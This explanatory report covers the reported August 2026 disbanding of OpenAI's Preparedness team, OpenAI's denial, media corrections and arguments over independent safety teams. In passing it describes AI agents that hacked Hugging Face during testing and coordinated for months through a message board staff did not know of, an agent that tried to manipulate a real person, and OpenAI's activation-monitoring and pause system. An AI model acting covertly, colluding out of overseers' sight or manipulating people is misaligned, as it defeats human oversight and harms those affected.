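TNW noted that OpenAI slowed the model in August, after the team most closely linked with that kind of caution had, by the Financial Times' account, already been disbanded. It added that the sequence did not prove a connection. The Astra decision does show that OpenAI could still test a model, compare the results with the framework and act on them about a week after the reported disbanding. Both OpenAI's denial and the Financial Times' account, in which the same work continued under different people, would lead one to expect this, so the decision is almost no evidence about whether the team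 still existed.

### The Financial Times report, 14 to 16 August

The report most likely appeared between Friday 14 August and Sunday 16 August. The earlier date comes from an Axios article that credited the Financial Times with the news that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left. Axios also listed other departures from the safety teams and mentioned a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models. It did not mention the end of the Preparedness team, which would have been the most important item on that list. The later date is that of the entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

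TNW (17 August), Engadget (by the early hours of 18 August) and the Israeli business site CTech (the same week) relayed most of what the Financial Times reported. They agree on the main points, but each includes details the others lack.

All three outlets reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. TNW and Engadget dated this to the end of July, while CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* said the decision came just days after the Hugging Face disclosure.

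All three also reported that the team's work would continue under senior staff in existing teams, who had divided it by subject, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. TNW added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but it objected to the new structure: "What changed is that no single team now holds the whole picture."

TNW wrote that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, and each round speeds up the next. It did not say whether this came from the Financial Times. TNW called the new job narrower than the old one and, "on most accounts", harder.

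CTech quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen had given a similar reason in July for merging safety with research. CTech did not report when or where Brockman said this, so it is unclear whether he meant a change to the Preparedness team or the July merger. If he meant the team, he had defended restructuring it shortly before a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded it. The restructuring and the denial could both be true, since a company can restructure a team without abolishing it. If he meant the merger, his remarks are not evidence of what happened to the team.

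According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI had described "staff cuts" as part of a "streamlining process" before its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had recently closed its video app, Sora. CTech reported that the offering could value OpenAI at about $1 trillion. It put the company's annual revenue at about $40 billion, compared with an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic.

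The listing is the weakest of these explanations for what happened to the team. Brockman's reason for the integration was that it would improve safety, while streamlining is about cost and focus. None of the three accounts shows that OpenAI counted catastrophic-risk testing among the side quests. Engadget's phrase "staff cuts" also fits poorly with TNW's statement that nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI may have used "streamlining" to describe that summer's whole reorganisation, which went well beyond safety.

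That reorganisation was large. TNW cited a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI during 2026, including Brad Lightcap, formerly its chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had moved to a part-time advisory role for health reasons. A person familiar with the changes told Axios that the exits were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Anonymous employees gave the Financial Times a much less favourable account of the repeated reshuffles.

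### OpenAI's denial, 18 August

Engadget published OpenAI's denial at 4:21 a.m. New York time on 18 August, and TNW added the same statement to its own article about six hours later. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded the Preparedness team and that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

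Those three areas are the tracked categories in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. According to secondhand accounts, the Financial Times had mentioned only biological risk and cybersecurity, as examples. If OpenAI's description is accurate, every risk it must measure under the framework has a senior person in charge, and someone above those people can see all three. This answers part of TNW's complaint that nobody had the whole picture, although TNW was writing about a team and OpenAI named an executive.

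The statement did not cover everything the Preparedness team had done. OpenAI named no leader for the framework's lower tier of research categories, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging. Some of the team's work, such as forecasting which dangerous abilities would come next, also cut across subjects, so having a leader for each subject does not ensure that someone will do it. The spokesperson did not say whether Jain would do this work herself or assign it to someone.

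Jain's title had also changed, from interim head of safety systems in July to "head of safety" in the denial. OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. TNW noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversaw this work. OpenAI still did not name the three research leaders.

Scandinaro might be one of the research leaders. His reported new subject, recursive self-improvement, is what the framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement describes. If he had become the research leader for that category, he would have gone from running the whole team to running a third of it, and OpenAI could reasonably say that the team continued. But TNW described his new work as studying the implications of self-improving AI, which sounds broader than measuring whether a particular model can improve itself. No outlet reported that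 he was a research leader.

On the day of the denial, OpenAI also published its post on the training pause, which described a new monitoring system. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

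Work of this kind goes on throughout training, whereas the Preparedness team was best known for testing finished or nearly finished models. The system makes Brockman's argument for integration more plausible, because people who have to stop a training run within half an hour need to work closely with the people running it. But the post does not mention the Preparedness team, even where it lists the staff who receive the alerts. It does not mention a research leader for cybersecurity either. Nor did OpenAI use the post to explain who was now responsible for catastrophic risk.

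### The corrections by Engadget and TNW

Engadget and TNW received the same statement but treated it differently. Engadget changed its headline to report the denial and wrote, "We apologize for the inaccurate information." It said it understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was "the only change to the team". Engadget did not name a source for this. The information probably came from OpenAI, since it directly followed the company's statement, and if so, it does not independently confirm the denial.

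TNW added a note above its article and left the original text unchanged. It admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and said it should have. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and argued that the assignment of biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams "is not in dispute".

TNW's approach was the more careful, given the evidence available that day. OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying the report, and the Financial Times had not retracted it. But the lack of a same-day retraction only weakly supports the report, because a newspaper needs time to go back to its sources.

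TNW also slightly overstates what was undisputed. OpenAI agreed that different people led different subjects, but not that this was new or that those people belonged to separate teams. If Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change, the subject leaders were already in place before the end of July, and OpenAI had removed the person between them and the head of safety.

### Agreed, disputed and unknown

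| Question | Financial Times, as relayed | OpenAI, or Engadget's understanding | Status on 18 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Scandinaro still lead the team? | No; TNW reports that he now works on recursive self-improvement | No, according to Engadget | Agreed that he left the post; OpenAI's statement did not mention his new job |
| Does the work continue? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Do different people lead different subjects? | Yes, for areas including biological risk and cybersecurity | Yes, for all three tracked categories | Agreed |
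| Where do those people sit? | In existing teams | Under Jain, the head of safety | Disputed, or described at different levels |
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes | Disputed |
| What changed at the end of July? | OpenAI broke up the whole team | Only the head changed, according to Engadget | Disputed |
| Who are the subject leaders, and how many staff do they have? | Not reported | Not stated | Unknown |
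| Who now prepares the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group? | Not reported | Not stated | Unknown |
| Will OpenAI appoint another head of preparedness? | Not reported | Not stated | Unknown |

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as disbanding a team. The Financial Times would be right if a team needs its own head and a remit distinct from those of other groups. On that definition, the Preparedness team ended when its head left without a successor and his staff began reporting to different managers. This would be true even if they all kept their jobs, ran the same tests and still called themselves the Preparedness team.

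OpenAI's denial would be right if a team is a group of people who do a recognisable job under a common manager. The job still existed, the three leaders reported to Jain, and replacing or removing a head does not usually abolish the group. The team had already continued under new heads after Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the post. This time, OpenAI did not name a successor. If Jain took over the role herself, the team went from a head concerned only with catastrophic risk to one who was also responsible for the rest of safety systems.

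Both accounts could therefore accurately describe the same arrangement, depending on the details. If the person in charge of biological risk worked inside a model-building group and took instructions from that group's manager, OpenAI's statement that all the leaders reported to Jain would be misleading. If the same specialists still sat together, with the same subject leaders as in June, the Financial Times' claim that OpenAI had disbanded the team would be wrong, and Engadget's apology would be fully justified. Organisation charts from June and August would settle most of this, but OpenAI published neither.

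Readers probably most wanted to know whether the people judging a model's dangers were independent of the people building it. TNW raised the concern that the decision to raise an alarm now belonged to senior staff "inside the teams shipping the product". OpenAI's statement offers some reassurance, because it places the research leaders under the head of safety and not under a product manager. But since July the head of safety had reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for research. The merger OpenAI acknowledged may have reduced the independence of its catastrophic-risk testing more than the reported disbanding, which it denied.

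TNW also gave the case for dispersing the work. A central risk team can file warnings that nobody acts on, and its assessments may not be written by the people who know the models best. Specialists who work beside the engineers can find problems earlier and get them fixed, and TNW noted that many security departments had reorganised this way and considered it an improvement. The arrangement becomes difficult when a specialist's finding would delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. A separate safety team gives that specialist a manager whose success does not depend on the release. It is hard to judge from outside the company whether Jain could fill that role while reporting to a head of research and safety.

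### Comparison with the three earlier dissolutions

| | Preparedness | Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | October 2023; about two years and nine months old at the time of the reported disbanding | Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about sixteen |
| Remit | Test OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks and work on ways to limit them | Research on future systems, advice on readiness, and promotion of the company's mission |
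| Source of the news | Financial Times; OpenAI denied it | Press reports that OpenAI confirmed, or the team head's own announcement |
| Fate of the head | Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI in another role, according to TNW | Sutskever, Leike and Brundage resigned; Achiam took a new title and left within months |
| Fate of the work | Divided by subject, with leaders for three areas under Jain | Staff moved to other teams, with few details |
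| Company explanation | Closer integration, according to Brockman, and a denial that the team had ended | Integration into other research, routine reorganisation, or none |

OpenAI denied this report, although it had confirmed similar news twice before. In February, it confirmed to TechCrunch that it had moved the Mission Alignment staff to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). OpenAI might be expected to confirm this report too if it were true, so the denial counts slightly in its favour. But a confirmation would have done OpenAI far more harm in August than in February, which gave it much more reason to dispute the word "disbanded". The company was preparing to sell shares, its models had just broken into another company, and it relied on the Preparedness Framework to justify its decisions about Astra.

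The fate of the work also differs, this time in OpenAI's favour. Morris (2024) reported that OpenAI folded Superalignment's remaining members into broader research. John Schulman took over alignment research from Leike but left for Anthropic three months later. When AGI Readiness ended, Brundage said where the economists were going but, as Fortune (2024) noted, did not specify how OpenAI would redeploy the others. For Preparedness, OpenAI named three subjects and the executive responsible for them, Jain. Outsiders can at least ask Jain about the work, although a named executive may leave quickly, as Schulman did.

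Scandinaro's case is most like Achiam's, because both men stopped leading a team and moved to work on the long-term effects of advanced AI. By Gizmodo's timeline, Achiam resigned around 7 July, about five months after his title changed. Leike had left in open protest and Brundage had explained at length why he was leaving, but TNW and Engadget quoted no statement from Scandinaro, who would know best whether he still had a team to hand over.

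Outlets that presented the reported disbanding as part of a pattern listed different earlier teams. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. CTech left out Superalignment and named AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as the "predecessors" of Preparedness, although both were younger than the Preparedness team or existed alongside it. The choice depends partly on whether Mission Alignment counts as a safety team. Ropek gives a reason to include it, since OpenAI had described the team's purpose as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If all three earlier teams count and the Financial Times is right, Preparedness was the fourth safety team OpenAI disbanded.

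Losing the Preparedness team would also have had more immediate consequences than losing any of the others, because OpenAI relied on the team's tests to decide whether to release a model. Someone had to take over the work at once, and OpenAI needed the test results more than ever in August because Astra was possibly at the Critical threshold.

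## Responses from safety researchers and from former and current OpenAI staff

Few people responded by name to the reported disbanding. O'Brien's Verge article, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, named one outside critic, Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever. TNW also named only Leike, and CTech named no outside critic. None of the three quoted Scandinaro or Jain, and the only words of Altman's that any of them reported were about "side quests".

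The three articles also didn't quote Miles Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo, Zvi Mowshowitz or Garrison Lovely, who had all commented on earlier departures from OpenAI. Nor did they quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the company, or two campaigning nonprofits, Encode and the Midas Project. They may still have commented elsewhere, since several of them publish mostly on social media or in their own newsletters. Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, who had just left OpenAI, would have known more than any of them, as would Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams who left in July, according to Axios. The articles don't quote these three people about the Preparedness team.

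Timing probably kept the number of responses down. OpenAI denied the Financial Times' report within about four days, which gave cautious people a reason to wait before commenting. Transformer, a weekly newsletter that collects experts' comments on AI, apparently published its 14 August issue, *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, too early to cover the report, and did not publish the following week.

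That issue does mention a Wired report that Scandinaro had left his post as head of preparedness but remained at OpenAI. His move was public by 14 August, and Transformer's summary of the Wired report does not mention the team being disbanded. This fits OpenAI's account slightly better than the Financial Times', because a reporter who knew that the whole team had been disbanded would probably have led with that, though Wired may not have known.

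Some comments from the same two weeks are about the Hugging Face incident or OpenAI's new model, Astra, though they look like responses to the reported disbanding.

| Speaker | Tie to OpenAI or a competitor | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Former co-head of Superalignment; joined Anthropic in 2024 | By 17 August, before the denial | OpenAI's neglect of safety, possibly in a remark from 2024 |
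| Unnamed staff and one unnamed source, in the Financial Times | Staff of OpenAI; the source's tie is not stated | Before the denial | Frustration, burnout and lack of focus |
| Unnamed analyst, in Engadget | Not stated | Not stated | Turnover in OpenAI's safety post |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Not stated | Closer integration of safety and research |
| Unnamed current and former employees, in Wired | Current and former staff of OpenAI | By 14 August, before the denial | Pressure to release products, after the Hugging Face incident |
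| Dean Ball | Works at OpenAI | By 14 August, before the denial | The slowdown of Astra |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 18 August, the day of the denial | The two-week training pause |

Ball and Pachocki defended the company's caution. Ball, whom OpenAI had hired to run its Strategic Futures team, said the restrictions on Astra slowed internal development but called them "the right decisions". Pachocki told reporters that AI companies and countries needed tools to coordinate pauses like OpenAI's. Fortune compared his language with that of a public letter calling for countries to pace AI development together, which leading safety experts had signed after the Hugging Face incident.

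Pachocki also said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood and could measure what its models can do. The Preparedness team's main job was to measure this, but he did not mention the team in Fortune's account.

### The Harry Potter comparison

Dent (2026) cites an unnamed analyst who compared OpenAI's safety post to a curse in Harry Potter. The analyst presumably meant the job of Defence Against the Dark Arts teacher, which nobody in the novels keeps for more than a year. Engadget later corrected the article, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

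Gizmodo had made much the same joke in July about Heidecke's exit, comparing safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming in Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Gizmodo's list included people in quite different jobs, such as Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health.

Aleksander Mądry was head of Preparedness for about nine months and Scandinaro for about five. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down in 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* called it the second big shake-up in the team's short history and noted that OpenAI had announced neither change publicly. OpenAI did not announce Scandinaro's departure either.

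Short tenures matter more for this job than for most. The head of preparedness had no vote on releases and had to persuade the people who did. That takes a reputation inside the company, which is hard to build in five months.

### Whether Leike said anything new

O'Brien wrote that the recent departures had led "some critics like Jan Leike" to tell the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". TNW gave the same complaint without quotation marks, writing that Leike "put it bluntly to the FT". Readers of either article would think that Leike had given the newspaper an interview about the events of summer 2026.

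Leike may have commented on the Preparedness team, but the only words O'Brien puts in quotation marks, "shiny products", date from May 2024, when Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also traces the remark to the posts announcing his resignation. If Leike had spoken to a reporter about the Preparedness team, at least one outlet would probably have repeated something he said about it.

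It is also unclear whether TNW is an independent source. It credits The Verge for another fact in the same article, and its sentence about Leike is very close to O'Brien's, so it may have taken the attribution from O'Brien. But TNW also reported staff frustration, which O'Brien did not, so it probably had some other access to the Financial Times' text.

The Next Web (TNW) had attributed the phrase correctly a month earlier. Its article *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, published on 11 July 2026, quotes Leike's sentence in full and says that he wrote it when he left.

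Most likely, the Financial Times included Leike's 2024 line as background and O'Brien took it for a new comment. Newspaper articles often contain sentences like "Leike, who resigned in 2024, said ...", which are easy to misread. Alternatively, a reporter may have called Leike and he repeated his best-known phrase. "Ignoring safety" is a harsher charge than letting it take a back seat, but it could be a loose paraphrase. The Financial Times' wording would settle the matter. Nothing the other outlets relayed shows Leike saying anything new in 2026.

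O'Brien and TNW both identified Leike only by his past at OpenAI and did not mention that he now worked for Anthropic. In May 2024 he was describing a company he had left that week. If he made the remark in August 2026, he was speaking as a rival's employee, with no first-hand view of how OpenAI had rearranged the Preparedness team, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He could still have been right, but readers needed to know where he worked to judge the remark. If the remark dates from 2024, it is not evidence about the reported disbanding.

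### What unnamed staff told reporters

The Financial Times also relied on unnamed sources. According to CTech, staff described growing frustration and burnout, and one source spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". TNW relayed that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

CTech placed these remarks after a list of departing executives and connected them with the whole "succession of changes" at the company. They are therefore complaints about a turbulent year, and neither outlet links them specifically to the Preparedness team. It also isn't clear that the "ball" was safety. CTech explained the concern by citing OpenAI's competition with Anthropic and its plans to sell shares, so the source may have been worried about the business. The source also said "they" where an employee might have said "we", although employees do talk about their managers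 that way.

Reporters normally know who their unnamed sources are, so remarks like these are decent evidence that some people in or near OpenAI were unhappy. The remarks can't show how many people felt that way, or whether any of them had worked on catastrophic risk.

Kahn's 2024 article on Superalignment's missing computing power also relied on anonymous sources, but they made specific claims that OpenAI could have rebutted, such as which executives had refused the team's requests. A "sense of anxiety" is too vague to rebut. One member of the Preparedness team saying, even anonymously, whom they reported to in June and in August would have been much more useful.

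Staff had a financial reason to stay anonymous. Many held OpenAI shares, which the company had recently been buying back in a $7 billion programme, according to Transformer, and a public quarrel before the stock market listing could have cost them money. Their complaints are somewhat more credible because they went against this financial interest, but people who lose influence in a reshuffle also have a reason to complain.

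Current and former OpenAI staff told Wired that pressure to release models and products quickly had "made it difficult for staffers to sufficiently prioritize safety, security, and alignment". They were discussing the background to the Hugging Face incident, and Wired published their remarks before the report that the Preparedness team had been disbanded. Such pressure is the main reason people give for wanting a separate safety team.

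### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence", and Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has applied the idea to AI companies. The first line is the people who run the business and are expected to manage the risks they take. The second line is specialists who set standards for the first line, check its work and challenge it. The third is internal auditors, who examine the other two lines and report to the board.

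At OpenAI, the researchers who train and test models day to day would be the first line of defense, and a Preparedness team with its own head would be part of the second. The closest thing to a third line is the board's Safety and Security Committee, although it is a committee that reviews reports, not a staff of auditors.

In these terms, the fear about the reported disbanding is that OpenAI merged its second line into its first. But under the model, the first line is also responsible for safety, so putting specialists among the model builders is a good idea in itself. It becomes a problem only if nobody outside the building teams checks their work. A company can have both a separate safety team and safety staff inside model development, though people often argue as if it had to choose.

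### The case for a separate team

The usual argument is about the safety team's independence. The Next Web reported in July that unnamed critics thought a safety team inside research had less power to delay or block a product than one that reported separately.

The Preparedness Framework leaves the key findings to judgement. When a result is unclear, a tester whose manager needs the model out by September may honestly read it in the model's favour, which is a greater danger than a tester hiding a bad result. Astra's cybersecurity results were unclear in early August.

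The remarks to Wired only partly support this argument. They suggest that the pressure was real, but staff felt it while OpenAI undisputedly had a Preparedness team with its own head, so having a separate team had not protected the rest of the company from the release schedule.

A second advantage of a separate team is that one group sees all the risks together. The Hugging Face incident shows why this matters. It started as a test of hacking ability and turned into a failure to contain and monitor the models. According to Fortune, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months beforehand and had left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know existed. A cybersecurity leader would naturally ask how well a model can hack, but in a structure divided by subject, it is less obvious who would ask whether several models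 are cooperating without the staff's knowledge.

OpenAI had already spread out the work before 2026. When Candela stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the company's preparedness work, focusing on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Because this divided the work by stage, a group that ran evaluations could still compare biological risk with cyber risk. In August 2026, OpenAI described a division by subject, in which each leader can follow one risk from the first test to the last safeguard, but only someone above the leaders can compare different risks.

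If the spokesperson's 2025 description was accurate, the team that the Financial Times reported had been disbanded had already shared its work with others for over a year, and the change at the end of July was smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests.

The remaining argument for a separate team is that it gives the work a clear owner. TNW wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold, and that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold that team to account afterwards.

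TNW was wrong about whose decision it was. OpenAI's leadership decided, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the Preparedness team was responsible for the evidence. That role is still valuable because a team that records its findings can later show what it told the people in charge, especially because the Safety Advisory Group changes its leadership every year. OpenAI told Obsolete that it did this to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with new perspectives, but a permanent team of testers would provide continuity more dependably than a committee with rotating leadership.

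### The case for safety staff inside model development

Mark Chen merged safety with research in July. According to The Next Web's summary, he reasoned that safety should shape a model from the start instead of being a final check before launch.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for his view. One of the models involved was unreleased and did its damage during testing. A team that mostly examined finished or nearly finished models could have done excellent work and still been too late to prevent it. As models become able to cause harm during training and testing, the final check before launch covers a smaller share of the danger.

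Model development staff also know the systems better. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that following agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI needed somebody to read the logs to catch the problem, rather than a deep study of catastrophic risk. The people who run the agents every day are better placed to do that than a separate group with many other threats to assess.

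Under the monitoring rules of 18 August, safety, security and research staff can also act faster, because they must pause a run unless they can quickly show that an alert is false. This power is stronger than any the framework gave the Preparedness team, which could only supply evidence and advice. But it applies only when a detector raises an alarm, so it would not help someone who had concluded over several weeks that a model was too dangerous to release. Research staff also help decide whether an alarm is false, even though the run may be their own.

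Independence does not guarantee good safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with no product to sell, yet Transformer reported that the institute had failed to put fine-grained controls on its tests and that one agent had tried to manipulate a real person as a result. The institute said it had prioritized building harder tests because models were improving so fast. OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate but still struggled to get computing power.

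Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, blamed this kind of lapse on the speed of AI development and the competition driving it. He also cited Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had said that the "extreme" measures needed to stop governments from stealing a model seemed incompatible, for now, with rapid AI development. If Hashim is right, giving the safety staff more time matters more than reorganizing them.

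Each side's argument is strongest for a different stage of the work. The people who monitor a training run should work closely with the team running it, because they may have only minutes to react. Judging whether a finished model has crossed a threshold takes days or weeks, the evidence is often ambiguous, and colleagues badly want a particular answer. Separating the evaluators from those colleagues matters most at this stage, for which OpenAI relied on the Preparedness team.

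### Facts that would decide between them

TNW's own proposed test was "whether the next pause gets announced by OpenAI, or discovered by somebody else". OpenAI announced its two-week training pause itself on 18 August, the day after TNW's article appeared. But a company with safety staff in either position could have made that announcement, so it does little to settle the argument, and several facts about reporting lines and powers would be better evidence.

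- **Who controls the three research leaders' pay, staff and computing power?** OpenAI said that they reported to Jain, whose own manager, Mia Glaese, was also responsible for research. If Jain sets their budgets and Glaese's own success does not depend on release dates, they have much of the protection that a separate team would give them. If model-building managers control those resources, reporting to Jain protects them very little.
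- **Can a research leader send findings straight to the Safety Advisory Group?** If someone responsible for research can revise a Capabilities Report first, then even an intact Preparedness team would have limited independence. If nobody can, it matters less where the leader sits.
- **Who can block a release?** Under the April 2025 framework, only the board could overrule OpenAI's leadership. A board committee that can check the evidence for itself would make up for a good deal of lost independence lower down.
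- **Who can overrule an alert?** If safety or security staff can keep a run paused when researchers call the alarm false, then staff working inside model development have real power to stop it.

In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's safety panel, led by Zico Kolter, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role" (Fortune, 2025). Calvin had reason to be wary of OpenAI, which had sent a subpoena to his home during its legal fight with Elon Musk. With its own staff, the panel could repeat a test or question a tester directly instead of having to rely on reports from the people it oversees.

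The most informative evidence would be a case in which a research leader thought a model was unsafe and the people building it wanted to release it. Astra does not provide such a case, because OpenAI presented its decisions about the model as the company's own and did not say whether anyone inside had argued against them.

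## How news media in different countries reported it

On Monday 17 August 2026, technology sites in at least seven countries retold the Financial Times' report. The earliest article came from the Chinese site IT Home, whose *OpenAI Said to Have Disbanded Its Risk Prevention Team as It Prepares for IPO* (2026) appeared at 7:03 a.m. in Beijing, when it was still Sunday evening in New York. Articles in Hebrew, Hungarian, Russian, Ukrainian, Portuguese and Spanish followed over the next eighteen and a half hours. OpenAI's denial appeared on Engadget about fifteen hours after the last of these. None of the writers therefore had the denial, though they did know that the story came from one newspaper and that OpenAI had announced nothing.

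### Headlines and suggested causes

The English headlines in The Verge and Engadget both said that OpenAI "reportedly" disbanded the team. Of ten versions published outside Britain and the United States, only two kept that qualification in the headline. IT Home used a Chinese phrase meaning "sources say", and the Hungarian magazine site PCW Plus began with "allegedly" (*Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, or "OpenAI has allegedly disbanded another safety team").

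Several outlets led with OpenAI's planned stock market listing. In Israel, Walla (2026) ran the headline "On the way to an IPO: OpenAI dismantled a team that dealt with catastrophic AI risks". The Hungarian site HWSW made the same connection in *Feloszlatta a mesterséges intelligencia által potenciálisan okozott katasztrofális kockázatokat felmérő csoportját* (2026), whose headline says that OpenAI disbanded its group for assessing catastrophic risks from AI. HWSW called the team another victim of the overhaul before the listing and wrote that the news was exactly as ominous as it sounded. It listed the departed heads of ethics and safety and asked what could possibly go wrong without them. It also noted that Altman had recently said developers might need to slow down advanced AI to avoid more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

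Of the headlines that mention the team's work, the most dramatic was the Brazilian site Canaltech's *OpenAI desmancha equipe responsável por "conter" rebelião de IAs* ("OpenAI dismantles team responsible for 'containing' AI rebellion") (Fischer, 2026). The article itself was fairly sober and linked the change to the listing and to Altman's instruction to concentrate on ChatGPT.

On the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, Miranda (2026) combined more causes than anyone else in *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA* ("OpenAI dissolves the team that assessed the catastrophic risks of its AI"). He mentioned the listing, the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's commercial fight with Anthropic's Claude, and said the decision came at the worst possible moment. He stated the dissolution as fact in the headline, but his first sentence used the conditional *habría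 disuelto*, which Spanish journalists use for claims they can't confirm. A few paragraphs later, he wrote without qualification that the reorganisation would leave OpenAI with no group devoted only to anticipating catastrophes.

Two sites in the region did not attribute the disbanding to recent events. The Russian site iXBT (2026), in *OpenAI Disbanded Its Team for Extreme AI Risks*, mentioned neither the listing nor Hugging Face. It described a move from a single team to shared responsibility and explained what that changed. Ukraine's Gagadget (2026), in *OpenAI Disbanded the Team That Saved the World from "Evil" AI*, gave a similar account but joked that OpenAI now considered a separate team for preventing a digital apocalypse old-fashioned.

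| Outlet | Country or language | Published, local time | Headline hedged? | Context it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Home | China | 17 August, 07:03 | Yes | Listing, earlier dissolutions, departures |
| HWSW | Hungary | 17 August, 12:28 | No | Listing, Hugging Face, departures |
| Walla | Israel | 17 August, 13:36 | No | Listing, reorganisation |
| iXBT | Russia | 17 August, 14:43 | No | Reorganisation only |
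| Gagadget | Ukraine | 17 August, 15:22 | No | Reorganisation only |
| PCW Plus | Hungary | 17 August, 15:21 | Yes | Earlier dissolutions, departures |
| Fischer, Canaltech | Brazil | 17 August, 12:02 | No | Listing, focus on ChatGPT, departures |
| Miranda, Hipertextual | Spanish | 17 August, 19:33 | No | Listing, Hugging Face, competition with Claude |
| CTech | Israel | By 18 August | No | Hugging Face, listing, departures |

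The tenth version was a German article, *OpenAI löst Krisen-Team für KI-Sicherheit auf* (2026), which the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de carried on 17 August. It was billed as explaining why OpenAI was dissolving its "crisis team" now, and its teaser attributed the news to "insiders".

Six of the ten reports linked the change to the listing, although that explanation had the least evidence. OpenAI's reported remark about "streamlining" became vaguer in translation. Fischer kept the English word and explained it as reorganising unnecessary steps or processes, while Miranda called it "optimisation".

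The Hugging Face incident is more natural to mention, since the team's work included hacking risks. CTech, the English-language technology site of the newspaper Calcalist, gave it the most weight. It added that models from Anthropic and Meta had since reportedly behaved in similar ways, which made a theoretical scenario look like a more immediate concern. But the incident is a better explanation for the interest in the report than for what OpenAI did.

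### Ten articles, one report

The outlets that repeated the Financial Times story added almost no evidence. IT Home, HWSW, PCW Plus, iXBT and Gagadget quoted nobody they had interviewed themselves. The staff remarks in CTech came from the Financial Times. Several of the other writers seem to have worked mainly from American summaries of the story, even where they credited the newspaper.

IT Home's reliance on The Verge is the easiest to see. O'Brien described the team's job as assessing serious risks, then added a sarcastic aside about the possibility that a model "could go rogue and hack another company". IT Home presented this joke about July's news as a straightforward example of the extreme scenarios the team prepared for. The example isn't false, because cybersecurity was one of the tracked categories. IT Home also repeated The Verge's doubtful attribution of a new remark to Jan Leike.

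Other articles have more in common with Engadget's. HWSW mentioned the closure of the video app Sora and the same two departures as Engadget, those of Chloé Bakalar and Johannes Heidecke. Fischer and Miranda both covered streamlining, the listing and Altman's "side quests" in the same order as Engadget. It seems more likely that they drew on two or three shared summaries, though each might have taken this from the Financial Times independently.

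Someone who saw the story in nine languages might reasonably have thought that it was well confirmed. It still rested on one newspaper's sources.

A few writers added their own reporting by reading OpenAI's documents. PCW Plus warned that the "alleged" end of the team did not mean the end of the safety rules with the same name, and pointed out that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still relied on those rules. iXBT also distinguished between the team and the rules.

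Miranda based his description of the team's work on OpenAI's October 2023 announcement. This gave his readers more background than most readers got, but it was out of date. He listed persuasion among the team's responsibilities without saying that OpenAI had removed it from the framework in April 2025. PCW Plus also included manipulation in its list.

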